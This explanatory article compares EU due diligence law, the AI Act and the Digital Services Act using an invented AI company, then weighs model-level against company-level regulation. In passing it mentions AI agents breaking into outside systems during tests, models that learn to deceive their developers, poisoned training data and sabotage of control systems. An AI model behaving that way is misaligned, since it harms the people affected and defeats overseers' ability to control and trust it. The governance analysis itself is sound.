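# How EU corporate due diligence law overlaps with the AI Act and the Digital Services Act on AI risk

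## What the three EU laws require of an AI company

Three EU laws require large companies to look for the harm they may cause and to reduce it, and a company that builds and sells advanced AI can come under all three. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) covers how a company affects people and the environment through its own operations, subsidiaries and supply chain. The AI Act covers AI products, with special duties for the most capable general-purpose AI models. General-purpose models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build them into many products. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online services and puts its heaviest duties on the largest platforms and search engines.

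Lawmakers wrote the three laws to address different problems. The CSDDD came out of a long campaign against forced labour, unsafe factories and pollution among the suppliers of big brands. The DSA was a response to concerns about illegal content and the effect of social media on elections and children. The AI Act began as product-safety legislation for things like recruitment software and medical devices, and lawmakers added rules on general-purpose models late in the negotiations, after ChatGPT had become popular. All three laws nevertheless use a similar method. The CSDDD calls it due diligence, a continuing process of identifying, preventing, ending and remedying the harm a company causes or is linked to. The DSA uses the same term in the title of its chapter on the duties of online services. The AI Act's model rules also require a company to assess risks and act on them, though they do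 not call this due diligence.

The EU amended two of the three laws in 2026. Omnibus I (*Directive (EU) 2026/470*) removed most companies from the CSDDD's scope and postponed the law for the rest. The AI Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*) delayed some of the AI Act's rules and changed who supervises certain AI products.

### Directives and regulations

The AI Act and the DSA are EU regulations. Once a regulation applies, it binds companies directly, without national legislation, and the same text applies in every member state.

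A directive requires the EU's 27 member states to achieve a certain result. Each state writes a national law to do so, a step called transposition, and companies then obey that law. The CSDDD is a directive, which is why its duties typically open with the words "Member States shall ensure that companies".

Omnibus I gives EU member states until 26 July 2028 to adopt laws implementing the CSDDD and requires them to apply those laws from 26 July 2029. Until then, the CSDDD itself imposes no duties on companies. France's 2017 due diligence law and Germany's 2021 law already impose duties, and the CSDDD allows both countries to adjust these laws to match its scope.

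Even after 2029, the rules may vary somewhat from country to country. Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2026), the CSDDD in its consolidated version of March 2026, bars member states from departing from the directive on core steps such as how a company identifies harm and how it handles complaints. Outside those steps, they may set stricter rules. They may also write more specific rules for particular products, services or situations, which gives governments some room to make special rules for data labelling.

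### Pellworth, an imaginary AI company

This section uses an invented company, Pellworth, to explain the three laws. Pellworth has its registered office in the United States, 3,500 employees and no branch in the EU. It earns €2 billion a year from customers in the EU, more of it in Germany than in any other member state.

Three of Pellworth's activities matter here. First, it trains a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) and sells access to it. Second, it runs a chatbot on that model, with a web search function that 60 million people in the EU use each month. Third, it buys data labelling from a contractor in Nairobi with 900 workers. Labellers tag text and images and rank the model's answers, and Pellworth trains the model on the results.

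### The AI Act: duties that come with the model

The AI Act sets different duties for AI models and AI systems. A model is the trained network, while a system is a working product, such as a chatbot, that a company may build around a model. Pellworth supplies both.

The AI Act's obligations for models apply when a provider places a model on the market, which the Act defines as first making it available in the EU in the course of business, for payment or free of charge. Pellworth's American address does not exempt it, because Article 2 covers providers "established or located within the Union or in a third country". This wording comes from the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

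Article 51 then sets out which general-purpose models have "systemic risk". The AI Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on those models. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also place a model in the class by decision.

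Nobody can read high-impact capabilities off a model directly, so Article 51 adds a presumption based on computing power. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary sums and multiplications that a computer carries out. For models of the usual design, engineers estimate the figure with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

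Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Suppose Pellworth trained a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training then took about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the threshold.

Under Article 52, Pellworth must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept this. High-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models, but the 10^25 compute threshold does not rise as models improve, so over time the presumption covers models that are no longer among the best. Article 51 lets the Commission amend the threshold to address this.

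The duties come in two layers. The first, in Article 53, applies to general-purpose models whether or not they carry systemic risk. Pellworth must keep technical documentation, give the firms that build on its model the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Because it is based outside the EU, Pellworth must also appoint a representative in the EU under Article 54.

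Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk only. Pellworth must:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

A provider can show that it complies by following the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security chapter covers systemic risk.

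The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises all this. Article 3 of the Act treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. The model duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine its provider. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that refusing a request for information is enough for a fine. Providers that had a model on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply.

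Pellworth's chatbot is an AI system, and the Act has separate rules for systems. For example, the company must let people know they are dealing with an AI and mark the text and images the system generates. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm White & Case, sets out the new dates. Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to add the marking. The much longer list of duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software for choosing among job applicants, will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 where the AI is a safety component of a product such as a medical device. Those duties apply to Pellworth only if it offers a system for a high-risk purpose.

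National authorities supervise most AI systems. According to White & Case, the AI Omnibus extended the AI Office's supervision to certain systems that a model provider builds on its own model, and to AI systems that form part of the largest platforms and search engines. Pellworth's chatbot fits both descriptions. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, notes that some systems remain under national supervision despite this change.

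### The DSA: duties that come with the service

The DSA applies to online services offered to people in the EU, and most of its rules are modest ones about notices, terms and transparency. Articles 33 to 43 contain separate rules for very large online platforms and very large online search engines. These rules apply to a service only if it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and the Commission has designated it. The Commission can adjust the threshold if the EU's population rises or falls by 5% or more, according to the text of Article 33 reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

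Until recently, it was uncertain whether a chatbot could count as a search engine under the Digital Services Act. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and it also designated Reddit and Roblox under the Act. The Commission's notice, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, gives the three services four months from notification to comply, which means January 2027. The designations brought the number of designated services to 28, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

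Suppose the Commission designated Pellworth's chatbot on the same day. Its 60 million search users put it well over the threshold. The company would then have to complete its first risk assessment under Article 34 by January 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), as the DSA is formally known, requires it to identify and analyse systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of the service, including its algorithms. "Systemic risk" has a broader meaning here than in the AI Act. It includes the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors and people's physical and mental well-being, and it does not depend on how capable the underlying model is.

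Pellworth must repeat the assessment at least once a year and before it adds any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks. For example, it would very probably need a new assessment before letting the chatbot remember users' political opinions and tailor search answers to them.

The next three articles say what happens after the assessment:

- Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks the company has found, such as changing the design of the service or testing and adapting its algorithms.
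- Article 36 covers crises. In a serious threat to public security or public health, the Commission can require the company to assess how its service contributes to the threat and to act on the result.
- Article 37 requires an independent audit at least once a year, at the company's own expense. If the auditor is not satisfied, the company has one month to report what it will do about the recommendations or why it will not follow them.

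The Commission alone supervises this section of the DSA. It shares supervision of the ordinary rules with national regulators.

It is unclear how much of the chatbot the DSA covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission regards ChatGPT as a "hybrid service", in which some answers draw on a web search and others come from the model alone. OpenAI reported 159.1 million EU users for search, who are only part of the chatbot's audience. The Commission has split a mixed service before, when it designated Snapchat's social network but not its messaging service. On that precedent, a Pellworth user who asks for today's election news would be using the regulated search engine, but a user who talks to the same chatbot about depression, without a search, might not be.

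Article 34 could be read more widely. It covers the service "and its related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as one of them. They add that even on the narrow reading, the assessment has to look at how the model works, since its training data and the way it ranks and cites sources shape the search answers. The second point seems safer to rely on, because the DSA expressly mentions algorithmic systems. Pellworth will therefore have to examine its model even if the DSA applies only to its search service.

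### The CSDDD: duties that come with the company

The CSDDD applies to companies based on their size, regardless of what they make. After Omnibus I, it covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover, and non-EU companies with more than €1.5 billion in turnover inside the EU. It also covers the parent of a group that meets these thresholds as a whole. In each case, the law applies only once the company has met the thresholds for two financial years in a row, and stops applying only after the company has failed to meet them for two.

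The old thresholds were 1,000 employees and €450 million. *Omnibus I* (2026), a summary by the law firm Clifford Chance, suggests the change may remove 70% of the companies that were in scope. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a group that monitors corporate conduct, cites a count by the Dutch research organisation SOMO, which found that 2,907 companies remain in scope.

The due diligence law covers Pellworth because it has €2 billion of EU turnover. Its workforce of 3,500 doesn't matter, since the test for non-EU companies has no employee threshold. If Pellworth had its registered office in Paris and the same workforce, it would fall below the 5,000-employee threshold for EU companies, and the main rule would not apply however much it earned. This is an odd result for the AI industry, where firms can have very high revenue and few staff. Temporary agency workers count towards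 the 5,000 as if the company employed them directly, but the Nairobi contractor's own employees do not.

A separate rule covers companies that earn more than €75 million in royalties from franchising or licensing in the EU and have more than €275 million in turnover. Licensing its models probably doesn't bring an AI company under this rule, which concerns agreements that give independent businesses a common identity, a common business concept and uniform methods, as in a restaurant chain. An ordinary contract for access to a model does none of these things.

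A company in scope must look for "adverse impacts", meaning harm to people or the environment through breach of the rights and prohibitions in the directive's annex. Article 5 requires it to build due diligence into its policies, identify and assess adverse impacts, prevent or end them, and provide a remedy for actual harm. It must also consult the people affected, run a complaints procedure, check whether its measures work and report publicly.

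This duty covers Pellworth's own operations, those of its subsidiaries, and its "chain of activities", which includes the data labellers. Article 3 defines the upstream part of the chain as business partners' activities related to the company's goods or services, including "the development of the product or the service". The definition doesn't name labelling, and no court has yet ruled on it. But the model learns from the labels, so labelling is very likely part of developing the product. The definition also includes indirect partners. If the Nairobi contractor passes some of the work to a smaller firm in Kampala, the people there are in Pellworth's chain too. Pellworth's chip suppliers are also part of the chain.

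The downstream part of the chain covers only partners who distribute, transport or store a product for the company or on its behalf. A bank that uses Pellworth's model to answer its customers does not distribute the model for Pellworth, so the bank's use falls outside the chain. The case of a cloud company that resells the model on Pellworth's behalf is less clear. It depends on whether a model counts as a "product" under the directive, because the downstream rule does not mention services and the drafters had physical goods in mind.

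Each member state must designate at least one authority to supervise compliance. The state where a non-EU company has a branch supervises it. If the company has no branch, or has branches in several states, the state where it earns the most is responsible. For Pellworth, that is Germany. From 26 July 2029, Pellworth must comply with the German law that transposes the directive, and its first annual statement will cover the financial year that starts on or after 1 January 2030.

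### Model, service and company

All three laws place duties on companies, but they regulate different things. The AI Act's systemic-risk rules are a form of product law and apply to models. The DSA's strictest rules apply to services, and the CSDDD applies to a company's conduct as a whole.

| | AI Act, systemic-risk models | DSA, largest services | CSDDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type of law** | Regulation | Regulation | Directive |
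| **Attached to** | A model | A service | A company |
| **Trigger** | Model on the EU market with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 training operations (Art. 51) | 45 million monthly EU users and designation by the Commission (Art. 33) | EU company: over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover. Non-EU company: over €1.5 billion EU turnover (Art. 2) |
| **Main duties** | Evaluate the model, mitigate risk, report incidents, keep it secure (Art. 55) | Yearly risk assessment, mitigation, yearly audit (Arts. 34, 35, 37) | Identify, prevent, end and remedy adverse impacts (Art. 5) |
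| **Supervisor** | Commission, through the AI Office | Commission | National authorities |
| **Applies from** | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Four months after notice of designation | 26 July 2029 |
| **At Pellworth** | The frontier model | Chatbot search, perhaps the whole chatbot | Own operations, data labelling, other suppliers |

The difference in what each law applies to matters most when something at the company changes. If Pellworth releases a second, smaller model trained with 10^24 operations, the Article 53 paperwork applies to it, but the systemic-risk duties do not, unless the Commission decides that the model belongs in that class anyway. If Pellworth also launches an image-sharing app with 5 million EU users, the app has to follow the ordinary DSA rules, but the company does not have to do a yearly risk assessment for it, even though it already does one for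 its chatbot. Neither launch changes whether the CSDDD applies to Pellworth. Both products become part of the company's own operations, and their suppliers join its chain of activities.

Pellworth could move its labelling work from Nairobi to Manila without changing its status under the AI Act or the DSA, and the CSDDD would still cover the work at the new contractor. But if Pellworth's EU turnover fell below €1.5 billion for two years, the CSDDD would stop applying to the company, including to its labellers. The model would be as capable as before, and the AI Act would still apply to Pellworth in full, as it would to a fifty-person start-up that had trained the same model.

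## The view that AI law should regulate the model

Many researchers and officials think the main law against catastrophic AI risk should regulate models. On this view, whoever trains a dangerous model should have legal duties, however small the company and whatever its customers do with the product. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* gives two examples of these risks: a model could make it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons, or it could act autonomously in ways that people fail to control. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) made an early case for regulating the most capable models, and the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models now puts much of that case into EU law.

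### Why the trigger should be the model

Suppose the fifty-person start-up trains a model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The model would be just as dangerous if Pellworth had trained it. Yet the start-up is too small for the CSDDD and probably has too few users for the DSA's strictest rules, which leaves the AI Act to address the danger.

Some small developers have strong models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that advised the state's governor, cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example and notes that even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may look small by number of employees. A test of company size can also catch a huge firm in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. The working group recommends choosing a threshold that fits the law's purpose. If the purpose is to stop people misusing a dangerous capability,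 the law should sort models by that capability.

In its comments on the report, LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, agreed that thresholds based on computing power are currently better than thresholds based on the developer, provided that lawmakers combine compute thresholds with other measures. The condition matters because these thresholds go out of date, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute an "imperfect proxy". The AI Act therefore lets the Commission designate a model on other grounds, such as its test results, number of users or access to tools. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model that the compute threshold misses.

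California's law combines a compute test with a revenue test. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a company is a "large frontier developer" only if it has trained a model above a compute threshold and its group had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The strictest duties apply only to these developers. For someone who thinks danger depends on a model's capabilities, the revenue test is a mistake because it exempts a start-up with a dangerous model from those duties.

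Starting with the model is also practical, because thousands of products may use the same one and the firms that build those products cannot easily inspect it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for company-level law in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, but even they accept part of this argument. They point out that a tendency to deceive people, for example, would arise during training, and that users would have little ability to detect it. A bank that buys access to Pellworth's model would have little ability to detect such a tendency, but Pellworth can at least look for it and retrain the model.

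### Testing a model against a threshold

A regulator can test a model. The developer first describes a capability that would be too dangerous without extra safeguards, such as giving a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon. Specialists then write tasks that a model with this capability could complete, and run the model on them. If the model comes close to having the capability, the developer adds safeguards or delays the release.

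Companies already base safety policies on what their models can do. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists twelve companies with published safety policies. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that every policy in its original study used capability thresholds for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves without human help.

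*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* adds that outsiders can sometimes repeat these tests to check a company's results. They cannot easily check its training compute. However, a developer can estimate compute before training starts, while test results come only after there is a model to test. The AI Act uses both. Compute brings Pellworth's model under the rules early, and Article 55 then requires Pellworth to evaluate it. This order also avoids a problem that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, which is that companies would have a reason not to test if a bad result brought them under the law.

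The Act requires evaluation and mitigation but does not specify how much help with a weapon is too much. It largely leaves companies to set the "stated threshold" at which they would hold a model back. The California working group considers it an open question which evaluations are reliable enough to use.

### What the Act took from product-safety law

EU product-safety law has a standard procedure. A toy maker checks a toy against the legal safety requirements, keeps a technical file, signs a declaration that the toy complies and puts the CE mark on it. An independent body has to check some riskier products. Shops can then sell the product anywhere in the EU, and national market surveillance authorities can test it later and order it off the market.

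The AI Act applies this procedure to high-risk AI systems, with the provider in the place of the toy maker. The Act also has a similar purpose, as it begins with the aim of improving the internal market through uniform rules (European Union, 2024). Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls the Act "product legislation" in an interview with Soares (2026) for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

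The chapter on general-purpose models keeps some of this. Placing a model on the market is still the central event, the provider keeps a technical file, and the Commission can take the model off the market. Recital 164, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, also gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation. Article 18 requires an authority to give reasons for a measure and normally to hear the company before taking it.

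In other ways the chapter is unlike ordinary product law:

| | Ordinary product-safety law | AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| **What the rules depend on** | The product's intended purpose | The model's capabilities, whatever its use |
| **Before sale** | Conformity assessment, often a CE mark | Notice to the Commission if the model has systemic risk; no approval or mark |
| **Main period covered** | Up to first sale, with monitoring afterwards | According to the Commission, from the main training run until retirement |
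| **Main harm in view** | Injury to users and people nearby | For systemic-risk models, large-scale harm across the EU |
| **Supervisor** | National authorities | The Commission, through the AI Office |

Under the AI Act, Pellworth must assess its model and reduce the risks, but it needs no permission to release it, and it is up to the Commission to step in if the work is poor. This is not quite what Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier described on 14 September 2026, when he said that companies have to prove their services are safe in order to operate in the EU, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*. Xinhua's *French experts recommend tighter regulation of generative AI* (2026) reports that a French expert commission would go further, with experts from several fields assessing the risks of any consumer generative AI system before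 it reaches the market.

### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

People who hold this view see the power to take a model off the market as the best reason to regulate models. Under the CSDDD, an authority can order a company to stop breaking the rules, but the directive has no procedure for recalling a product. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" (European Commission, *Article 93*, amended text).

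Restriction could bar Pellworth from offering one version or function in the EU. Withdrawal stops further supply. Recall goes further by getting back or disabling what customers already have. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, so the Commission will have to adapt both to models.

Suppose the AI Office suspects that Pellworth's model can help criminals break into hospital networks. It can demand documents under Article 91 and access to test the model under Article 92. It may then open a "structured dialogue" with Pellworth. If Pellworth offers to add safeguards, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. Otherwise, the Commission can request measures under Article 93, and Pellworth risks a fine if it refuses.

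The conditions for these measures are oddly uneven. The Commission can request steps to reduce a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". For withdrawal and recall, Article 93 requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably still expect strong evidence before it upheld a recall.

A model that customers reach only through the company's own servers could be withdrawn very quickly. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that US government blocks on Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed how fast a model can become unavailable. ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, writes that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases" on criteria it has not specified. Governments can clearly force a withdrawal, and the AI Act at least sets out a procedure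 for it in advance.

Recall works much less well for an open model, because anyone can download its parameters and nobody can get all the copies back. The Commission accepts that safeguards are easier to remove from open models, and says providers may need to deal with systemic risks before releasing them. This is a problem for supporters of model-level law, because DeepSeek, their standard example of a small firm with a strong model, releases its models openly. The law can apply to such a firm, but recall, its strongest remedy, may come too late.

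Withdrawal also applies only within the EU. If Pellworth's model were withdrawn from the EU market, someone in another country could still use it to design a virus, and the virus could reach Europe.

### One supervisor for the whole EU

The AI Act leaves most enforcement to national authorities, and the law firm Orrick (2024) describes the Commission's sole control of the model rules as an important exception. The drafters gave the Commission this control for reasons of expertise. The European Commission's *Recital 162* refers to making the best use of "centralised Union expertise", and *Recital 148* to building up such expertise at EU level.

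The CSDDD would divide this work among countries, with Germany supervising Pellworth and perhaps another country supervising its closest rival. If both had to judge whether a frontier model was dangerous, each would need people who could test such models. Few companies build them, so a single office can get to know all of these companies and compare their safety work.

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. That is a small team to supervise some of the world's richest companies. Its size is also an argument for keeping it together, since dividing the staff among 27 national authorities would give each little more than one person. Cornelißen reports that by the end of August 2026 the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, mainly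 firms that were not already in informal contact with it.

In September 2026, after AI agents from several companies had got into outside computer systems during tests, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. When a journalist asked about the proposal, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards, according to Soares. A few days earlier, Regnier had said that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, later praised the AI Act as a strong basis for dealing with AI agents.

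Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also defends it, but he told Soares that the AI Office needs political backing, resources and technical expertise to use its legal powers, which extend to recalling a model. This seems a fairer description than the Commission's. The powers cover models on the market, but experts disagree about whether they cover models still in testing, and 36 people may not be enough for either.

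### Risks that come from combinations

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that some risks do not come from any single model. Pellworth, for example, might have a powerful agent that has no secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model that does. Each might pass its own tests, but an employee who connected them could create a danger that neither posed alone. Pellworth might also run hundreds of small models together, each below the compute threshold. Or its managers might quietly abolish the committee that reviews risky releases, without changing any model.

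Defenders can answer part of this from the Act. The Commission lists "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, among the factors that can make a less advanced model a systemic risk. Article 55 also covers risks from a model's development and use. Pellworth should therefore test its agent with the tools people will give it.

That answer works for one regulated model and its tools, but less well for the hundreds of small models, because the Commission would have to designate them one by one and each looks harmless on its own. On a page about AI agents written before August 2026, the European Commission described its thinking as "only preliminary" and mentioned a tender for help with testing them. The Code of Practice includes some guidance on how companies should organise safety work, which is relevant to the abolished committee, but signing it is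 voluntary.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a company-level law for the biggest developers would also miss some of the danger if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller ones. They suggest a possible compromise, in which training a powerful model brings a company under the law and the duties then cover its conduct as a whole. Their examples show that duties limited to one model are too narrow, but give much weaker support for the claim that company size is a better trigger than capability.

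### Replacing a withdrawn model

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, regards market restriction as one of the Act's strongest tools but doubts that it prevents repeat incidents. Pandit told Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the model and now uses a different one. The new model may well have the same fault if Pellworth trained it the same way.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, anything the original provider develops from the same large training run remains the same model. Pellworth therefore could not escape a withdrawal simply by training its model a little more and renaming it, at least if the courts accept the guidelines, which are not binding. But a model from a fresh training run would be new, so Pellworth would have to assess it and the Commission would have to build a new case.

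Another company could also supply the replacement. Under the guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Pellworth's model, that threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and the Commission estimates that training on roughly that scale costs tens of millions of euros. Removing a model's safeguards can cost far less, so a firm that did this to an open model would normally not be covered by the rules for model providers.

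Pandit suggests using other powers alongside withdrawal, such as checking whether companies keep their Code of Practice commitments, or cutting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem. Binding commitments under Article 93 might also help. The article does not expressly limit them to a single model, so Pellworth could promise to correct its training method for later models too. But Pellworth would have to offer this itself, and a company with a replacement ready has little reason to do so.

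## The view that AI law should regulate the whole company

Withdrawing a model does not change the company that made it. Pellworth would keep the same training methods, security and managers, and would probably start work on a successor. Some researchers therefore want the law to cover the whole developer. There are two such proposals, and people easily confuse them because both place duties on a company instead of a product.

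Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan set out the idea of entity-based regulation in July 2025 for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. It addresses the same dangers as model-level law, such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and AI that deceives its developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply it only to the biggest AI developers, which they estimate to be five to ten firms in the United States. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

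Under the UN's 2011 principles on business and human rights and the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises, businesses of every size and in every industry should carry out human rights due diligence, which includes looking for harm to people in their own operations and among their suppliers. The CSDDD later turned part of this into law for very large companies.

At Pellworth, an inspector under an entity-based law would want to know who can copy the model's parameters and who can overrule the safety staff. A human rights reviewer would look at the labellers' pay and hours, and at how the images they view affect their mental health. Both might visit the contractor in Nairobi, the reviewer to protect the labellers and the inspector to protect the model. Labelling staff handle the training data, and Ball and Ramakrishnan mention attacks in which someone plants messages in that data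 so that the model malfunctions later.

The argument for human rights due diligence is that some of the harm from making AI is unrelated to what the finished model can do. Labelling violent images can traumatise workers, and mining metal for chips can poison rivers. Pellworth chooses its contractors and sets their prices and deadlines, so it has some power over these conditions. Its duty to look for such harm also stays the same when it replaces a model.

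### Risks outside the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that some of the worst risks at an AI company do not come from the properties of any model. Pellworth might guard a new training algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own powerful model. The theft would be just as serious even if Pellworth's own model passed every safety test. The company might also hire someone without proper checks who then sabotages the systems that keep its models under control.

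Internal use is another example. Suppose Pellworth never releases its best model but uses it to trade on financial markets. The danger then depends partly on the model and partly on the money, software and staff that Pellworth commits to the trading. If Pellworth instead uses a model with hidden faults to train the next model or monitor its network for intruders, the faults could spread to everything that depends on that work.

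Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with drugs and banks. American law regulates drugs largely product by product, and a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what the manufacturer does later. A failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product risky, so the law mostly regulates the bank. A chatbot on Pellworth's servers is more like the bank's product, because Pellworth can change it at any time. The bank comparison works less well for an open model, which is closer to the pill once people have downloaded it.

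Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes company-level measurements of how much of the research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Outsiders have also begun to study how AI companies do their research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, whereas an entity-based law could make such access compulsory and give a regulator the full evidence.

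Testing a finished model provides little information about the commercial pressure on the people who decide whether to release it. ARI writes that over the past two years the three leading developers have all retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, without endorsing it, that the law could require a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, or independent auditors for especially risky decisions. Their approach could also involve much lighter rules, such as simple disclosure, or much heavier ones, such as the constant inspections at nuclear power plants. An article in Lawfare describes another design, in which an industry body would make binding rules for all frontier developers under government supervision.

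### Duties that do not depend on a new model

A law that regulates individual models has to define when a changed model becomes a new one, as the Commission tries to do in its guidelines. Ball and Ramakrishnan think any such definition will be either too strict to work or too loose to catch important changes, since companies constantly adjust, combine and extend their models.

They would instead require a company to report at regular intervals. In each report, the company would state whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or running, and how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to bring a big gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. If Pellworth gave an old model new tools and the model suddenly became good at hacking, nobody would need to decide whether it was legally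 a new model.

The company would still have to judge which gains are big and which risks are substantial, and the regulator might disagree. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that measuring capabilities remains hard. Their proposal usefully removes an argument about definitions, but the harder scientific problem of measurement is the same under both kinds of law.

### How compute thresholds go out of date

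In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care against mass casualties and other severe harm from their models. It set a coverage threshold of 10^26 training operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The same month, OpenAI first released o1, whose skill came largely from reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) and extra computing time for each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly below the bill's threshold.

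They add that the operations have become harder to count. If Pellworth uses one model to write training text for another, the law has to specify whether that work counts towards the second model's total. It also has to specify whether the rules cover a smaller model built on a more efficient design that a large model produced.

Anthropic's figures from December 2026 are a good test of this argument. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the company's record on one measure of progress. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), adds that this figure includes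 reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not reach it by leaving out the later stages of training.

SB 53, the narrower law that California passed in 2025, also uses a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations. A model can therefore be among the best in the world without being a "frontier model" under California law. Ball and Ramakrishnan were right about that threshold, as became clear in less than a year and a half.

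The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 is ten times lower. Pellworth's model, at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, falls below California's threshold but above the EU's. Still, a lower number only buys time. If developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability, a simple formula shows how long a threshold will keep catching it:

years left = log(C ÷ T) ÷ log(g)

Here C is the compute that the capability takes today, T is the threshold, and g is how many times more efficient training becomes each year. If a capability needs 10^26 operations today and efficiency triples every year, the AI Act's presumption will no longer cover every model that has it after about 2.1 years. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, that happens after about 15 months.

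Measuring models differently might not help. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan replied that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, and that companies could easily manipulate it. This supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's view that nobody has found a better model-based trigger than compute.

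Their $1 billion test counts salaries, experiments and failed attempts, not just the cost of a single training run, so it would almost certainly cover a company like Anthropic however efficient its models became.

### SB 53 as a hybrid

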